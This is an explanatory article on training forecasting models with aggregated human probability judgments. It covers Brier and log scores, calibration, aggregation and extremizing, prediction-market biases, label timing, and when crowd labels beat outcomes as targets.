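# Training models on aggregated human probability judgments without rationales

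## Probability forecasts and the three things a model can be trained on

A probability forecast is a numerical estimate of how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Forecasting websites collect forecasts from many people and combine them, for instance by taking the median, while prediction markets produce a probability through trading. The resulting crowd probability is often accurate but usually comes without an explanation. Researchers have used these probabilities to train language models since at least 2022. Statistics, the psychology of judgment and machine learning all bear on how much a model can learn from crowd probabilities and what it misses without the reasons behind them.

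### A question about a ceasefire

The forecasting website Metaculus opened the question *Will there be a bilateral ceasefire in the Russo-Ukraine conflict before 2026?* on 20 December 2024 and set it to close on the last day of 2025. When 1,764 people had entered forecasts, the combined forecast was 30%, with a range of 20% to 44%. By the time there were 1,772 forecasters, it had fallen six points to 24%. Users could list factors that might influence the forecast, but nobody had done so at either point, so there was no record of why it changed.

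Suppose a model trains on the number 30, along with the text of the question and that day's news. It can learn almost nothing general from one such example. From ten thousand, it might learn several things that are all compatible with the number 30: how often wars of this kind stop within a year, how far a crowd's forecast moves when two governments announce talks, or that questions containing certain words tend to have low numbers. The last would be of little use on a new kind of question.

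Besides the crowd's number, a developer could train a model on the outcome, which becomes known at resolution, when someone records how the question came out. Patheos' *Checking Our Predictions for 2025*, a blog post that checks old predictions, confirms that there was no ceasefire in 2025. The outcome target is therefore 0, and it would have been 1 if there had been a ceasefire. The target doesn't show how likely a ceasefire had looked beforehand, and it would still be 0 if negotiators had missed a deal by an hour.

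A judgment-only target is the crowd's forecast of 0.30, without the outcome or any reasons. It records what a large group of people concluded from the news at the time. A mixed target combines the crowd's forecast with the outcome.

The remaining signal is a rationale, the written reasons that accompany an estimate. The Metaculus figure has none attached, but a forecaster on another platform, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, wrote one about a ceasefire in 2025. The forecaster gave four reasons for doubt: Ukraine's military position was not collapsing, the two sides were as far apart as ever, the Trump team was relying on strong-arm tactics, and a temporary truce would help only Ukraine. On the other hand, the resolution criteria were easy to meet, because an agreement that held for a single day would count, and either side might sign one while planning to break it. Under the heading "Why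 might you be wrong?" the forecaster named a complete reversal by Putin or Zelensky.

Because the bar is low enough for a sham truce to count, forecasters can give the same probability for different reasons. Suppose one forecaster gives a lasting peace 5% and a sham truce 25%, while another gives a lasting peace 30% and never considers a sham truce. Both enter 30%, but they would disagree sharply on a related question that Metaculus listed beside this one, about how long a 2025 ceasefire would last. A model trained only on the 30% gets no information about which beliefs produced it.

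### Scoring a probability

Every experiment on forecasting models needs a way to grade a probability once the answer is in. The usual one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome o:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Lower scores are better. The crowd's 30% forecast on the ceasefire scores 0.09, its 24% forecast scores about 0.06, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question. The score over many questions is the mean of the individual scores.

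The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, write as

logarithmic score = o log f + (1 − o) log(1 − f)

In this form higher is better. The literature is untidy about signs: Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat every score as a reward to maximise, while most later work, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), treats scores as penalties. With a minus sign in front, the logarithmic score is the penalty that machine-learning engineers call cross-entropy or log loss. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes. For an event that does happen:

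| Forecast | Brier score | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 6.91 |

The Brier penalty levels off at 1, and the log loss has no ceiling.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If a forecaster believes that the event has probability q and states f, the expected score is

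q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on f, and the first is smallest when f equals q, so q is the only best forecast and the rule is strictly proper. Scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome would instead reward exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 30% expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 30% but only 0.30 for saying 0%. Gneiting and Raftery class simple accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecast fell on the right side of 50%, as proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 30% would earn the same score by saying 1% or 49%.

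The leftover term q(1 − q) is the score that even a perfectly informed forecaster must expect, which is 0.21 on a question whose true probability is 30% and about 0.01 on one at 1%. A model can get a good average score just because its questions are easier. Gneiting and Raftery therefore hold that scores are directly comparable only on exactly the same set of forecasts.

They also show that a strictly proper score can be used as the loss function for fitting a model. With enough data, and under suitable conditions, the parameters with the best average score approach the true ones. If the crowd probability c replaces q in the algebra above, the best answer becomes c. Training on outcomes therefore pulls a model toward how often such events happen, while training only on judgments pulls it toward the crowd's probability.

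### Calibration and discrimination

A single average score mixes two abilities, one of which is calibration. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events they put at 70% occur. One question is not enough to measure calibration, because the absence of a ceasefire fits a forecast of 30% nearly as well as one of 20%. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into narrow bins by probability, compares the stated probability in each bin with the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps.

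Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect discrimination. Because a forecaster can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) recommend separate diagrams for calibration, discrimination and overall performance.

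The paper that introduced the Brier score contains a neat case. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, looked at ten real forecasts from a period in which it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster with no ability to tell a wet occasion from a dry one does best by saying 30% every time. That forecaster's calibration is perfect, and the AUC is 0.5. The mean score is

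0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21

The ten actual forecasts scored about 0.095. Brier's figures are twice as large, 0.42 for the constant 30% and 0.19 for the actual forecasts, because the original formula adds the errors for rain and for no rain. Someone planning a picnic would learn nothing from the constant 30% that wasn't already in the climate records.

Forecasts can also have the reverse failing. Suppose a forecaster says 60% before each of the three wet occasions and 40% before each of the seven dry ones. The forecasts rank every wet occasion above every dry one, so the AUC is 1, but each forecast is 40 points from the outcome, so the Brier score is 0.16. Anyone who noticed the pattern could correct these forecasts by reading 60% as "rain" and 40% as "dry". The constant 30% can't be corrected this way because it doesn't distinguish wet occasions from dry ones.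 This matters when training on crowd forecasts, because a consistently underconfident crowd is a much smaller problem than an ignorant one.

### How a target changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on a smaller set of examples, each pairing an input with a target answer. A loss function measures how far the model's own answer is from the target, and an optimiser adjusts the model's internal weights slightly to reduce the loss. Suppose the model forecasts 50% on the ceasefire. With log loss and the standard output layer for yes-or-no questions, training pushes the output toward the target in proportion to the gap between forecast and target, which is 0.5 for the outcome of 0 and 0.2 for the crowd's 0.30. Repeated training on that question alone would move the forecast toward 0% if the target is the outcome and toward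 30% if it is the crowd's forecast. Training on a rationale works the same way, except that the model learns to produce the text piece by piece and the loss applies to each piece.

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) is an early example of training on a mixed target. The researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to predict, for each day a question was open, the average of that day's crowd forecast and the eventual outcome. On the ceasefire question, which resolved no, a crowd forecast of 30% would have given a target of 15%. They reasoned that a crowd revises its forecast as evidence comes in, and that training only on final outcomes would leave out those revisions.

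In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to the same question without being given an answer to copy. Each response is typically some reasoning that ends in a probability. A program gives each response a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Suppose four responses to the ceasefire question end in 10%, 25%, 35% and 60%. If the reward is the negative Brier score against the outcome, a choice that Lee and colleagues report from earlier experiments, the 10% response gets the highest reward. If the reward is closeness to the crowd's 30%, the 25% and 35% responses tie for the highest. They would earn the same reward even if one rested on a careful reading of the negotiations and the other on confusion about dates. Training "without rationales" here means that no human reasons enter the reward, although the model writes out its own.

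### Why anyone would train on the crowd's number

Training on outcomes means waiting for questions to resolve. In the question set of *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), the average wait between forecast and resolution was 38 days, which is relatively short. *Ukraine Ceasefire Odds Fall to 44%* (Mann, 2026) reported that in early November 2026 the prediction market Polymarket put the probability of a Russia-Ukraine ceasefire by the end of 2027 at about 44%. A developer could have trained on that probability the same day, but might have had to wait until the end of 2027 to train on the outcome.

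Some forecasting questions never resolve. Lee and colleagues give the example of whether ChatGPT had a positive impact on English education, which people can hold sensible views on but no official will ever settle. Zou and colleagues built the Autocast dataset from 6,707 questions in three public forecasting tournaments. Half had not resolved at publication, and a few concerned events decades away. The researchers proposed training on the unresolved questions anyway, using the crowd forecast in place of the missing answer.

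Rationales are also scarce because they take effort to write. A related question, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *When will a bilateral ceasefire or peace agreement in the Russo-Ukraine conflict* (2025), drew 862 forecasts from 121 people, about seven each. Entering a new number takes seconds, but explaining one's reasons again at every revision takes much longer. The reasons people write down may also differ from the ones that moved them. Some of a forecaster's thinking can be tacit reasoning, which shaped the estimate but was never written down and perhaps could not have been, and a list of reasons drawn up afterwards may leave out the ones that mattered.

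Crowd probabilities, by contrast, are a by-product of forecasting. Each Autocast question has a series of them, from the day it opened to the day it closed. But they exist only for questions that people have forecast. ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, has a crowd probability for every question taken from a market or from Metaculus, but none for the questions it generates from databases, according to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026). For the generated questions, the paper's system can start from how often similar questions resolved yes. That rate is 23% for questions about whether a count in ACLED, a database of armed conflict, will show any increase, and it is the same for every country and month.

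## How many estimates become one probability

Even when many people have forecast a question, someone has to choose a rule for combining their estimates into one number. Suppose five people estimate the probability of an event as 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Common rules give anything from 0.70 to 0.85, and the result becomes the target for a model trained on the crowd's judgment.

### Means, medians and log-odds

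The mean of the five estimates is 0.74, and the median, the one in the middle, is 0.70. Another method averages log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), so 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

On this scale 50% is zero, and there is no upper or lower limit. Going from 90% to 99% is a slightly bigger step than going from 50% to 90%. The five estimates have log-odds of 0.41, 0.85, 0.85, 1.39 and 2.20. Their mean is 1.14, which converts to a probability of about 0.76. Extremizing, which moves a combined probability away from 50%, usually means multiplying the log-odds by some factor a. With a = 1.5, the log-odds rise from 1.14 to 1.71 and the probability to about 0.85.

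The last column below replaces the forecaster at 0.9 with someone who is nearly certain.

| Method | Five estimates | With 0.999 in place of 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Mean of log-odds | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mean of log-odds × 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

One overconfident person can shift the log-odds average a lot, and a forecast of exactly 1 would make it infinite. The median can respond too little to extreme forecasts. It would still be 0.70 if the two highest forecasters both moved to 0.99, even if they had good reason to.

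Any of the averages can also give some people more say than others:

weighted mean = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an elaborate version from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. For its ordinary teams in the last season, the project kept only the most recent 20% of forecasts on a question, gave the most accurate forecaster about 16 times the weight of the median one, and extremized the result with a = 1.5. If the person who gave 0.9 in the example had 16 times the weight of each of the others, the weighted mean would be 0.86, close to that person's own estimate.

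People are good at different subjects, which a fixed weight doesn't account for. In *Deep Neural Ranking for Crowdsourced Geopolitical Event Forecasting*, Nebbione, Doran and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to pick the more accurate of two forecasts, given the forecasters and the question's topics. It chose correctly more than 80% of the time on average, but that figure is probably inflated because a bug let some test examples into the training data.

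Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In an example on its help page, the crowd's forecast falls 20 points over five days although nobody changes their mind. Alex forecasts 80% on all five days, Bailey forecasts 60% for three days and then withdraws, and Cedar forecasts 20% from the second day on. The crowd's forecast is 70% on the first day, 60% on the next two, and 50% on the last two. A model trained on each day's number would learn to connect that fall with whatever was in the news.

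How much complex aggregation methods improve on simple ones seems to depend on the crowd. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier conclusion by Winkler and Poses that simple averages do about as well as more complex methods, or better. For years Metaculus ran a more complex aggregate alongside its median, with a weight and a calibration correction for each user. On questions that resolved in 2021, this aggregate had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the median, and Metaculus deprecated it in November 2024. Weighting and extremizing helped the Good Judgment Project's ordinary teams more, together improving their score from 0.114 for a simple average to 0.102.

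*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes one-size-fits-all methods, such as simple averaging, from customised methods that need data on past performance, meaning performance on resolved questions. A judgment-only target built with accuracy weights or a fitted extremizing factor is therefore not purely a judgment, because it contains information from the outcomes of earlier questions, though not from the outcome of its own.

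### Shared and independent evidence

Take two people who both start at 50% and whose evidence moves each of them to 70%. Each has found evidence that favours the event by 7 to 3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, in the sense that they are related only through the event itself, the odds multiply:

(7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9, which is a probability of about 84%

If both people read the same article, there is only one piece of evidence, and the answer stays at 70%. The mean, the median and the mean of log-odds all give 70% in both cases.

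The same example shows why an average of good forecasts is too cautious. Suppose the two people answer thousands of questions using independent evidence, always say either 70% or 30%, and are both perfectly calibrated. When they both say 70%, their average is 70%, but the event happens 84% of the time. When they both say 30%, their average is 30%, but the event happens 16% of the time. The average is right only when they disagree, since it is then 50% and the event happens half the time. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved more generally that any weighted average that gives weight to two or more distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. The average therefore needs recalibrating even when every individual forecast is calibrated, and they proposed fitting a curve to do this.

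In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) report that extremizing improved the Good Judgment Project's averages. They at first attributed this to the ends of the probability scale. If the best possible forecast is 0.99, a forecaster's random error can raise it by only 0.01 but lower it by much more, so the mean of many noisy estimates falls below 0.99. If that were the explanation, the median would not need extremizing, since half the errors still fall on each side. To their surprise, extremizing improved the median too.

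Their other explanation is that people hold back because they know they are missing something. A forecaster with one strong clue might think that it points to 90%, then say 70% because there may be contrary evidence out of sight. This is sensible for an individual and can improve that person's own score. But if other members of the crowd have the missing pieces, their average is more cautious than their combined evidence justifies. Baron and colleagues model the holding back as multiplying the log-odds by some c below 1. Their correction is

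t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

which is the same as multiplying the log-odds by a, so a = 1/c undoes the caution. Because the median suffers only from the holding back and the mean suffers from both effects, comparing the best a for each would in principle show how large each effect is. They also found cases where the best a was below 1, presumably because the original judgments were far too extreme.

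In the two-person example, the right factor is 2 if the evidence is independent and 1 if it is shared. For ten people with independent evidence, it would be 10. The right factor therefore depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) uses this to explain why teams of superforecasters, people selected for sustained accuracy, often need little or no extremizing. They know a lot and share it within their teams, so little of the information is held by only some members. The Good Judgment Project's fitted factors match this only loosely, because the factor for superforecasters (1.32) was lower than for ordinary teams (1.5) but still meant a fair amount of extremizing.

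Satopää and Ungar (2015) and *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) both describe extremizing as moving a forecast away from the prior probability or average rate, which need not be 50%. Suppose events of some kind happen 20% of the time, and two people with independent evidence both say 40%. Both have evidence that the event is more likely than usual, so their combined forecast should be 64%. Doubling the log-odds in the usual way instead lowers the forecast to 31%, because 40% is below 50%. Extremizing forecasts of rare events away from 50% can therefore move them in the wrong direction.

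A probability without a rationale gives the aggregator little information about whether forecasters relied on the same evidence. Suppose two forecasters both say 70%. If their rationales cite the same news report, the overlap is obvious. If one cites troop movements and the other a negotiator's travel plans, there is a case for going above 70%. Without the rationales, a fixed factor of 1.5 produces 78% every time, which is six points too low if the evidence is independent and eight too high if it is shared. *Combining Probability Forecasts* notes that a long enough series of one person's forecasts can in principle show how much information that person is using, but most people don't make a long series of forecasts on most questions. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, warns of a more practical problem. The factor is one more free parameter, so the value that was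 best on one set of past questions may not suit the next.

### Market prices

A prediction market contract pays a dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people read a price of 70 cents as 70%. On most exchanges, traders trade with one another through an order book, a public list of offers. The resulting price depends on how much money is bet on each side, and it is not the mean of the traders' beliefs. Suppose the five forecasters from the earlier example have equal budgets and spend everything on whichever side they think is underpriced. For each dollar the market will pay out, a "yes" buyer puts in the price and a "no" buyer puts in the rest, so the share of money on "yes" must equal the price. For these five people, that happens at 0.70. If the person at 0.9 has ten times as much money as each of the others, it happens at 0.79. Traders' budgets therefore weight their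 beliefs, much as accuracy weights do in a poll, but this helps only to the extent that the traders with more money are right.

Some markets use an automated market maker instead, a program that always stands ready to trade. In the version that the Good Judgment Project used, the price depends on the number of "yes" shares (y) and "no" shares (n) sold so far and on a constant b:

price = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

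The project set b at 250. Buying 100 "yes" shares in a new market moved the price from $50 to $59.87, on a scale where a winning share paid $100 of play money. The log-odds of the price equal (y − n)/b, so each purchase of "yes" shares adds to the log-odds. This may help a market avoid the problem of shared evidence. If the price is 70%, a trader who has only the article that everyone else has read has no reason to buy, while a trader with new evidence can push the price toward 84%. But traders have to guess which evidence the price already reflects, because nobody attaches reasons to a trade.

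Atanasov and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of markets with prediction polls, in which people state probabilities and an algorithm combines them. In the tournament's final season, four groups forecast the same 136 questions. Two groups traded in markets with an automated market maker and two worked in polling teams whose members could talk to each other. In each format, one group consisted of superforecasters, who had finished in the top 2% of their group in an earlier season, and the other of ordinary forecasters. The researchers' Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so the table halves them:

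| Format | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market | 0.108 (404 people) | 0.087 (122 people) |
| Team poll | 0.102 (430 people) | 0.078 (139 people) |

The difference between markets and polls could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13), but the difference of about 21% between superforecasters and ordinary people was very unlikely to be. A simple average of the superforecasters' forecasts scored 0.083, better than the elaborate algorithm's weighted and extremized forecast from three times as many ordinary people. Even two superforecaster teams, 24 to 28 people in all, scored 0.088 on average. The organisers did not assign superforecasters to markets or polls at random, which weakens the comparison of those formats among superforecasters more than the comparison between superforecasters and ordinary people.

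All four groups had small calibration errors, and the superforecasters' whole advantage lay in discrimination, which recalibrating an ordinary crowd's labels can't supply.

The superforecasters' market prices were also too cautious. Extremizing them with a = 1.32, a factor that also worked best on the previous season's market data, improved the score from 0.087 to 0.081 and closed most of the gap with the polls. Part of the polls' apparent advantage therefore came from extremizing the polls but not the prices.

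### How accurate the numbers are

Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes the site's crowd forecast as well calibrated and reports that it placed in the 99.5th percentile of entrants in the 2023 ACX forecasting contest and the 97.7th in 2024. Reported Brier scores for the whole site differ. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a forum post, took a figure of 0.126 from the site's track-record page, but a reader who later tried to reproduce it with what seemed the right date filter got 0.092. A summary score depends on which questions it includes and when in each question's lifetime the forecasts are taken.

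For markets there is now an enormous amount of data. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on Polymarket and on Kalshi, a US exchange under federal regulation, up to the end of 2025. The Kalshi results by subject were:

| Subject | Expected calibration error | Discrimination component (higher is better) | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Politics | 0.117 | 0.147 | 0.119 |
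| Entertainment | 0.022 | 0.087 | 0.160 |
| Finance | 0.016 | 0.083 | 0.156 |
| Weather | 0.016 | 0.057 | 0.172 |
| Sports | 0.008 | 0.063 | 0.185 |
| Crypto | 0.007 | 0.073 | 0.174 |

Political prices have by far the worst calibration and also the best Brier score. They are much better than sports prices at separating events that happen from those that don't, but they are too close to 50%. Under the slope that Le estimated for political contracts about a week before they close, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 83%. Polymarket's political prices are also too close to 50%, while its sports and crypto prices are close to calibrated. Short-term weather prices on Kalshi are too extreme.

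Separate work supports the sports result. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, tested Polymarket prices on 1,136 markets from the 2026 NBA season and found a calibration error of 0.0275 and a Brier score of 0.203. The Brier score is worse than the 0.119 for politics mostly because basketball games are hard to predict.

The political figures matter most for training because so many forecasting questions are about politics. Compression toward 50% across a whole subject is label bias, so a model trained on more examples of it would learn the same caution more thoroughly. More examples would help if the error varied at random from question to question, because a model can average out that kind of label noise.

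### Known faults

Betting researchers have written about long-shot bias, the tendency for bets on unlikely outcomes to do worse than bets on favourites, since the 1940s. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examines 588 million Polymarket trades for this bias. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, while purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents. But the result for cheap purchases depends on how the trades are weighted. With equal weight for every contract, they lost 6.3 cents per dollar. With equal weight for every group of related contracts, such as those on all the candidates in one election, they gained 4.1 cents. The bias was robust in politics and crypto and absent in sports.

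These losses make little difference to probability labels, though they matter a good deal to gamblers. If contracts at 5 cents lose 6.3% on average, the events happen about 4.7% of the time. Even with a 19% loss, they would happen about 4% of the time. The compression of political prices in the middle of the scale is a much bigger error. Averages over a whole platform can also hide errors that cancel out. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) warns that in temperature markets, combining cheap contracts on extreme readings with expensive ones on the most likely reading can hide opposite movements at the two ends of the price scale.

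Market prices can also be less reliable when few people are trading, because the last price may be days old or may reflect one person's hunch. On Kalshi, the median contract had 47 trades over its lifetime. Le excluded contracts with fewer than ten, so the calibration figures describe the more actively traded ones. In an earlier season of the IARPA tournament, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to an order-book market or one with an automated market maker. On 147 questions, the order book scored 0.123 and the market maker 0.106 (lower is better). The order book did worst relative to the market maker on questions with fewer than about 100 traders and in the early part of a question's life.

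When forecasters copy each other, their estimates are no longer independent evidence. If the second forecaster sees the first one's 70% and copies it, both estimates rest on one person's work, and extremizing them makes the combined estimate worse. Metaculus hides the crowd's number for a while after a question opens so that early forecasts don't anchor later ones. After that anybody can look, and since the crowd's number is usually good, copying it is a decent strategy. The count of 1,772 people on the ceasefire question is therefore a poor guide to how many separate lines of reasoning went into the 24%.

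The evidence on manipulation is indirect. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe screened out accounts that did most of their trading with a few partners, a possible sign of wash trading, in which people trade back and forth to create the appearance of activity. These were 17.7% of accounts but only 3.9% of the money spent. Such trades needn't move the price, but they would distort a label that weights prices by trading volume. Le found a pattern that might be more serious in Kalshi's political markets, where trades of more than 100 contracts took place at more compressed prices than single-contract trades did. Economic theory suggests the opposite, since better-informed people should place larger bets. Somebody trying to move a price could produce this pattern, but so could hedging or partisan enthusiasm. Le doesn't claim to know the cause, and the effect wasn't robust on Polymarket.

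Metaculus leaves bots out of its aggregates by default, but this doesn't exclude people who ask a language model before entering a number. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus analyses, even the site's professional forecasters use language models. The synthesis also cites a study of 991 people in which access to a GPT-4-Turbo assistant improved accuracy by 24% to 28%. On Polymarket, researchers can follow accounts but can't tell how many people are behind them, and a program can operate an account as easily as a person can. A developer who trains on a recent crowd probability is therefore training partly on the output of other models. The labels may well be more accurate as a result. But if thousands of forecasters consult the same few models, they will share those models' mistakes, which no method of averaging can remove.

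### Correcting the numbers afterwards

If a crowd's errors are consistent, past outcomes can show how to correct them. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a shift s and a slope b:

logit(corrected p) = s + b × logit(p)

When s is zero, this is the extremizing formula again, with b as the factor. A slope above 1 makes underconfident forecasts more extreme, and a slope below 1 makes overconfident ones less extreme. Le's slope is 1.83 for Kalshi politics markets between two days and a week before closing, and 0.69 for weather markets in the last hour.

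Isotonic regression assumes less about the shape of the error. It fits the best curve that never goes down, so a higher original forecast never gets a lower corrected one. If events at 60% happened 66% of the time and events at 65% happened 62% of the time, the method merges the two groups and gives them one value between 62% and 66%. It needs more data than a two-number formula because it can fit accidental bumps that the formula would smooth over. Le used it to check the slopes and found that a Kalshi price of 75 cents corresponded to 89% in politics and 69% in weather. A single curve for the whole exchange would fall between those values and be wrong for both categories.

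Neither method helps when there is no consistent error to correct. Jia and colleagues fitted an isotonic curve to earlier NBA games and found that it barely improved the 2026 prices. Recalibration seems to help language models more. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of forecasting bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Comparing a recalibrated model with an unadjusted crowd is therefore unfair to the crowd, whose forecasts might also have improved with recalibration.

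A steadily rising curve also preserves the order of the forecasts, so Platt scaling with a positive slope can't change the AUC within the group of questions it corrects. The correction may not work on new kinds of questions. Le's statistical model filled in missing combinations of subject, time and trade size well, but it did poorly on subjects missing from its data. Without data on a new kind of question, there may be no way to know whether the crowd's 70% means 83%, 70% or something lower.

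### When someone took the reading

A crowd probability needs a date because the crowd's estimate changes as news arrives. Suppose a market stands at 30% for 80 days, then an announcement sends it to 95% for the last 20 days before the event happens. The average price over the whole period is 43%. A developer who uses 43% as the target for a model reading the news on day 10 is training it to match a number that reflects an announcement 70 days away. If the announcement had instead sent the price to 5% and the event had not happened, the average would have been 25%. The average shifts toward the outcome in both cases, so the target mixes the crowd's early estimate with information about the outcome, even if nobody intended it to.

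This harms training less than evaluation. If prices are well calibrated, a market at 30% should get the good news about 28% of the time and the bad news about 72% of the time, and the average of 43% and 25% in those proportions is about 30%. Over many questions, the late news cancels out on average but adds noise. In evaluation, a crowd "forecast" that includes the last 20 days will beat any model that had to answer on day 10, so the comparison can't be used to judge which forecasts better. Giving the model articles from those last 20 days would be worse still, because it could learn to find the answer in them instead of forecasting.

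Jia and colleagues avoided the problem by rebuilding each NBA price from only the trades made before a cutoff. Moving the cutoff from a day before the game to an hour before improved the Brier score from 0.2047 to 0.1999 and the AUC from 0.741 to 0.753. The gain is small because little news about a basketball game arrives on its last day, whereas a day can settle a question about a ceasefire or a court ruling. Precise timing also requires accurate timestamps. Those in Le's Polymarket data were off by around three hours, so Le dropped the last three hours before closing from the comparison between exchanges.

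Labels can also be too old. If most of a question's forecasters last visited a week ago, the median still reflects last week's news. Training a model on that median alongside today's articles teaches it to ignore the articles. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists stale crowd forecasts among several untested explanations for a disappointing attempt to tune a bot toward the Metaculus crowd. Weighting by recency helps only if some forecasters have returned to the question. The *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) used a cleaner method, at least for a contest, in which Metaculus ranked entrants solely on a snapshot of every forecast standing at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on January 17.

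## Crowd probabilities and outcomes compared as training targets

A forecasting model has to learn probabilities, and a single outcome is a very poor estimate of a probability. Training on correctly recorded outcomes does avoid the errors that crowd probabilities can contain even when they are dated correctly. The better target depends mostly on whether the crowd's errors cancel out and on how many similar questions the model is trained on.

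### The error in one label

Suppose an event has a true probability p of 30%, given everything anyone could have known on the day of the forecast. The outcome target will be 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise. It averages 0.3 over many such events, so it is an unbiased estimate of p. But each single outcome is either 0.7 too high or 0.3 too low, and the expected squared error is p(1 − p) = 0.21. This equals the variance of the outcome and the expected Brier score of a perfectly informed forecaster.

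The crowd probability c is the true probability plus two errors:

c = p + b + e

Here b is the label bias, the crowd's average error on questions of this kind, and e is the label noise, which varies from question to question and averages zero. If the noise has standard deviation s, the expected squared error is b² + s², because the cross term 2be averages zero. A crowd that is five points too high on average, with ten points of noise, has an expected squared error of

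0.05² + 0.10² = 0.0025 + 0.01 = 0.0125

This is about one-seventeenth of the outcome's 0.21. On a single question, the crowd's probability is a much better estimate of p than the outcome is.

The crowd's advantage over outcomes is smaller for events that are nearly certain to happen or not to happen. When the true probability is 2%, the outcome's expected squared error is about 0.02, so a crowd that was typically 14 percentage points off would be no better than the outcome. At 30%, the crowd would typically have to be 46 points off to lose its advantage.

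### What the model ends up with

A model doesn't store labels one by one, or at least it isn't supposed to. It learns a rule that turns an input, such as the question and some news articles, into a probability, and many questions look more or less alike to it. Let m be the average crowd probability over all questions with the same input. If the model predicts f for that input and the loss is the squared distance from the crowd's number, the expected loss is

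(f − m)² + variance of c

The best f is m, as in the algebra for the Brier score. Log loss gives the same answer because it is linear in the label, so it depends on the crowd probabilities only through their average. With enough data and a flexible enough model, a model trained on judgments therefore learns to predict the crowd's expected probability given the input, which is p + b if all the questions with that input have the same p. Averaging removes the noise but not the bias. In the example, the model's prediction converges to 35% as it trains on more questions of the same kind, while a model trained on outcomes learns 30%.

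Both averages depend on what the model can see. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the probability supported by all the information available on a given date from the probability supported by the articles a model has actually found. A proper score rewards the model for reporting the second. Suppose a crowd correctly gives 90% to half of a set of questions and 10% to the other half, because of news that is missing from the model's articles. The model can't tell the two halves apart, so training on either target teaches it to say 50%, which is the right answer given what it has read. The crowd's labels vary around 50% with a variance of 0.16, against 0.25 for outcomes. Some of what looks like noise in the labels therefore comes from information the model lacks, and it averages out as noise does.

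### How many similar questions it takes

If a model could average the labels of n questions that were alike in every relevant way, its expected squared error would be

outcomes: p(1 − p) / n

crowd probabilities: b² + s² / n

The two are equal when

n = (p(1 − p) − s²) / b²

In the example this is 0.20 / 0.0025 = 80. The crowd's probabilities are the better target when there are fewer than 80 similar questions, and outcomes are better when there are more.

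The number of similar questions needed before outcomes become a better target than crowd probabilities depends heavily on the crowd's bias. It is 500 with a bias of two points and 20 with a bias of ten. If the crowd has no bias, its probabilities remain the better target however many questions there are. Le estimates a larger bias in real political contracts, where those priced at 70 cents come true about 83% of the time. With the same ten points of noise, outcomes would become a better target than those prices after about eight similar questions.

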